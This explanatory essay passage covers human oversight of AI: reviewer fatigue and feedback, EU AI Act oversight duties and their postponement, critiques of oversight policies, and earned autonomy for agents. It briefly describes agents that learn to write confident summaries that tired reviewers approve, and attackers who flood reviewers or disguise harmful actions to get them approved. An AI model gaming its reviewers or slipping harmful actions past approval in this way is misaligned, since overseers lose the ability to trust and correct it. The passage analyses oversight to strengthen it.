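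For the clinic, then, frequent rotation may achieve little on a quiet day, while a backlog calls for shorter sessions or more staff. Rotation also has a drawback that fatigue studies don't measure. A nurse who moves to another task every 20 minutes has to regain context each time, and one who rotates between clinics may never learn where a particular model goes wrong. Mitchell and colleagues also propose rotating people between assisted and unassisted versions of the same task, which would provide practice as well as rest. They cite no trial of this with AI agents.

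### Feedback on missed errors

People who never learn what they missed have no reason to check differently. In *Looks Fine to Me*, participants fixed more silent defects after they had seen their results, though practice may explain some of the gain. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey found a related effect in 2008 with 24 people running a simulated process plant. Those who had seen the automated aid fail during training later checked more of the evidence behind its advice than those who had only heard that it could fail. Seeing failures reduced complacency but did not eliminate it.

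Routine feedback can also backfire when errors are rare, because nearly all of it confirms that approving was correct. In visual search experiments published in 2007, Wolfe and colleagues countered this by interrupting long stretches of rare targets with brief retraining periods in which targets were common and people received full feedback. When targets became rare again and the feedback stopped, people remained willing to report them.

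The clinic could copy the method by starting each shift with ten minutes of practice drafts, half of them wrong, and then showing nurses the answers. For ten nurses working 20 days a month, that takes about 33 hours a month. Nobody seems to have tested whether the effect lasts through a shift of reading messages, so the clinic would have to compare detection rates with and without the practice. Mitchell and colleagues instead propose giving reviewers who miss a planted error a break, a change of task or retraining. That is also untested, and a nurse who loses an afternoon to retraining may see it as punishment.

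### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act divides responsibility for human oversight between providers, which develop AI systems or sell them under their own name, and deployers, which use them. *Article 14* requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, override the system's output and stop it.

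*Article 26*, in the same Commission edition, requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions and to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also monitor how the system operates and keep its logs for at least six months. *Article 72*, in the same edition, requires providers to collect and analyse data on a system's performance for as long as it is in use.

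Most of these duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the main rules for high-risk systems because standards and national authorities were not ready. The rules will now apply from December 2, 2027, for listed uses such as screening job applicants, and from August 2, 2028, for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

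| Duty | Who must meet it | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Support staff's understanding of AI (Article 4) | Providers and deployers | Applies, in a weaker form since July 2026 |
| Design for effective oversight (Article 14) | Providers | Postponed to December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Assign competent overseers and monitor use (Article 26) | Deployers | Postponed to the same dates |
| Monitor performance after sale (Article 72) | Providers | Not itself postponed, but depends on rules that are |

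Article 72 has little practical effect so far, because the rules that define high-risk systems and set their requirements have been postponed. Article 4, which does apply, used to require employers to take measures to ensure that staff understood AI well enough. Since July 27, 2026, employers have only had to help staff develop that understanding, and the new text states that they need not guarantee any particular level.

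Even after 2028, the rules will not cover many systems. A system already on the market when the rules begin to apply is covered only if its design later changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030. A change in the workflow, such as the loss of the pharmacist's check, does not count as a design change.

Companies cannot avoid the rules for high-risk AI systems simply by adding a human reviewer. According to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026), the European Commission's draft guidelines state that human involvement "has no effect on the classification of the system". Agence Europe's *European Commission consults on draft guidelines clarifying classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) reported that the Commission would issue separate guidelines on how to comply.

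### Does the law require proof that oversight still works?

None of these articles explicitly requires a company to measure what share of errors its reviewers catch, before or after release. Article 14 comes closest by requiring that people can oversee the system "effectively". Because Article 72 requires providers to check that their systems continue to comply, a strict regulator could argue that a provider must find out whether this is still true after release. But the required data concern the system's performance, so a provider could plausibly meet the duty with error rates and complaints. The Commission must publish guidance and a voluntary template for this monitoring by September 2, 2027, and could include reviewers' detection rates.

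The AI Act requires awareness of automation bias but does not require that the bias be reduced. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that this duty falls on the provider, although the bias occurs at the deployer and depends partly on how the deployer organises the work. They also expect the duty to be hard to enforce. To prove that an overseer relied too much on a machine, a regulator would often need to know the right decision, and for many decisions nobody does. Planted errors would partly solve this problem, because whoever plants them knows the right answer.

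Laux and Ruschemeier note that a European Parliament opinion warned that people who work with AI may miss chances to gain experience and refine their skills. The final AI Act omits this warning. Laux and Ruschemeier propose that the Act's technical standards refer to current research on automation bias. There is still time for this, because only the standard on quality management had been published by October 2026, when the European Parliament updated its timeline, *AI Act* (2025).

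The Act specifies the form of the check in one case, remote biometric identification, such as a face match from a camera. At least two competent people must verify the identification separately before anyone acts on it. Separate verification matters because few of the double-checks in the children's hospital were independent. But European or national law can exempt police, border and asylum authorities if the requirement is considered disproportionate.

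A deployer can satisfy the wording of some rules by doing very little. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* reports that companies asked to document human oversight tend to point to an organisational chart and assume it is enough. A chart can show who is responsible for reading AI drafts, but not whether that person still catches errors such as wrong doses.

### Can oversight rules make a bad system acceptable?

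Ben Green argued in 2022 that rules like these can do harm. Green examined 41 policies that prescribe human oversight of government algorithms, such as risk scores in courts. He argued that people mostly cannot do what the policies expect, because they are poor at judging when an algorithm is wrong, and that the policies legitimise flawed systems. An agency can answer objections to an algorithm by pointing out that a person makes the final decision, and when something goes wrong, that person is blamed instead of the officials who bought the system.

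Michigan's fraud cases fit the criticism fairly well, since the agency's findings were far from reliable even when staff were involved.

Green proposes that agencies justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that any proposed human oversight works, and submit the justification and evidence to public review before adoption. Others accept much of the criticism but would make oversight testable throughout a system's use. *When Does AI Augment Work?* notes that audit trails and sign-off rules depend on reviewers keeping the capacity to use them, and warns that this competence "does not persist automatically". The workflow records it proposes would also cover significant errors and changes in people's skills. Employers would also have to give reviewers enough substantive work and enough exposure to the AI's failures to stay in practice.

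Both positions demand evidence but differ mainly on when to collect it. A study that justifies oversight before adoption assumes the workflow will stay fixed, as much as any other pre-deployment evaluation does, so Green's public review could approve a check that stops working a year later. Repeated tests address that problem, but they too can legitimise a bad system if the planted errors are easy to spot or if nothing happens when reviewers miss them. A test answers Green's objection only if the organisation has committed in advance to restrict or withdraw the system when the results are poor.

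Human involvement can be valuable even where reviewers miss many errors. A person wrongly accused of fraud, for example, still needs someone with the authority to listen and reverse the decision. But a low detection rate among routine reviewers is a reason not to count their review as protection in a safety assessment.

### The Singapore Consensus and earned autonomy

Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) set out a different approach for AI agents in the 2026 Singapore Consensus, which has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. They believe people cannot approve every action as agents take on longer tasks, and should instead decide at set points, chosen according to how risky, sensitive and reversible an action is. Singapore's own framework for agents, which they cite, lists four triggers for approval: high stakes, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour and limits the user has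 set.

An organisation can require approval for an agent's actions at first, then relax the requirement as the agent proves reliable. Developers would build the means to pause an agent and use performance data to decide when it needs less approval. Deployers would choose the kind of oversight that suits their work. Bengio and colleagues describe similar practices already used in industry. For instance, OpenAI's Operator agent asked users to confirm consequential actions, required them to watch it on sensitive websites, and refused some tasks.

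Giving an agent more freedom based on its recorded performance has a weakness if the data come from reviewers. Suppose an agent makes 20 harmful mistakes in 1,000 actions. If its reviewers catch 16, its recorded error rate is 1.6%. If they grow careless and catch only six, the recorded rate falls to 0.6%, and the agent appears to have earned more freedom although it is no better. Mitchell and colleagues describe a similar loop in training. If developers treat approvals as a sign of success, they may train agents to produce confident summaries that tired people approve. An organisation therefore has to measure how many mistakes its reviewers catch before it can trust the record they produce.

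Bengio and colleagues list research after deployment as a priority, including research on when and how oversight shifts. They also note that attackers might flood a reviewer with requests, or write harmless-looking summaries, to get a harmful action approved. A detection rate measured on ordinary mistakes would not show how well the reviewer handles these attacks.

### Who should act when a check weakens

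Developers usually can't see the workplace. The company that made the clinic's model does not know that the nurses are short-staffed or that a manager has dropped the pharmacist's review. But it may know some things the clinic doesn't. Anthropic could compare approval rates across many users of Claude Code, whereas a single customer would have had only its own. A developer that finds customers approving nearly everything can investigate, redesign the screen or warn them, and only the developer can change the product for all of them at once.

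The deployer can see the workplace but may gain from cutting the check. In the worked calculation, with nurses catching 80% of wrong doses, the pharmacist stops 20 more each month. At two minutes a reply, reading 10,000 replies takes 333 hours, or about 17 hours for each wrong dose stopped. If most of those mistakes never lead to a complaint, dropping the check saves the clinic money and harms its patients. Managers can make this choice without being callous, because they see the pharmacist's hours every month but rarely see the injuries the pharmacist prevented.

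Mitchell and colleagues recommend that the person who oversees an AI system should not benefit from approving its output. The same principle can apply to managers. Someone who is not responsible for the clinic's budget, such as a safety officer or an outside inspector, could see the test results first and decide whether a check can be removed. A small clinic may need to bring in someone from outside.

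Once the AI Act's high-risk rules apply, deployers will have to follow the provider's instructions. A provider could use those instructions to state the detection rate its safety assessment assumes and require the deployer to test for it twice a year. A provider acting alone has little reason to do this, since customers may prefer a rival with simpler instructions. A common standard would remove that disadvantage, much as the FAA's training rule did for airlines.

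Measurement also has to be compulsory, or honest deployers will be at a disadvantage. Under Article 26, a deployer that has reason to think a system presents a risk, even when used as instructed, must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend its use. A clinic that plants errors and finds that its nurses miss most of them might therefore have to stop using the model, while a clinic that never tests them may have no reason to suspect a risk and can keep using it.
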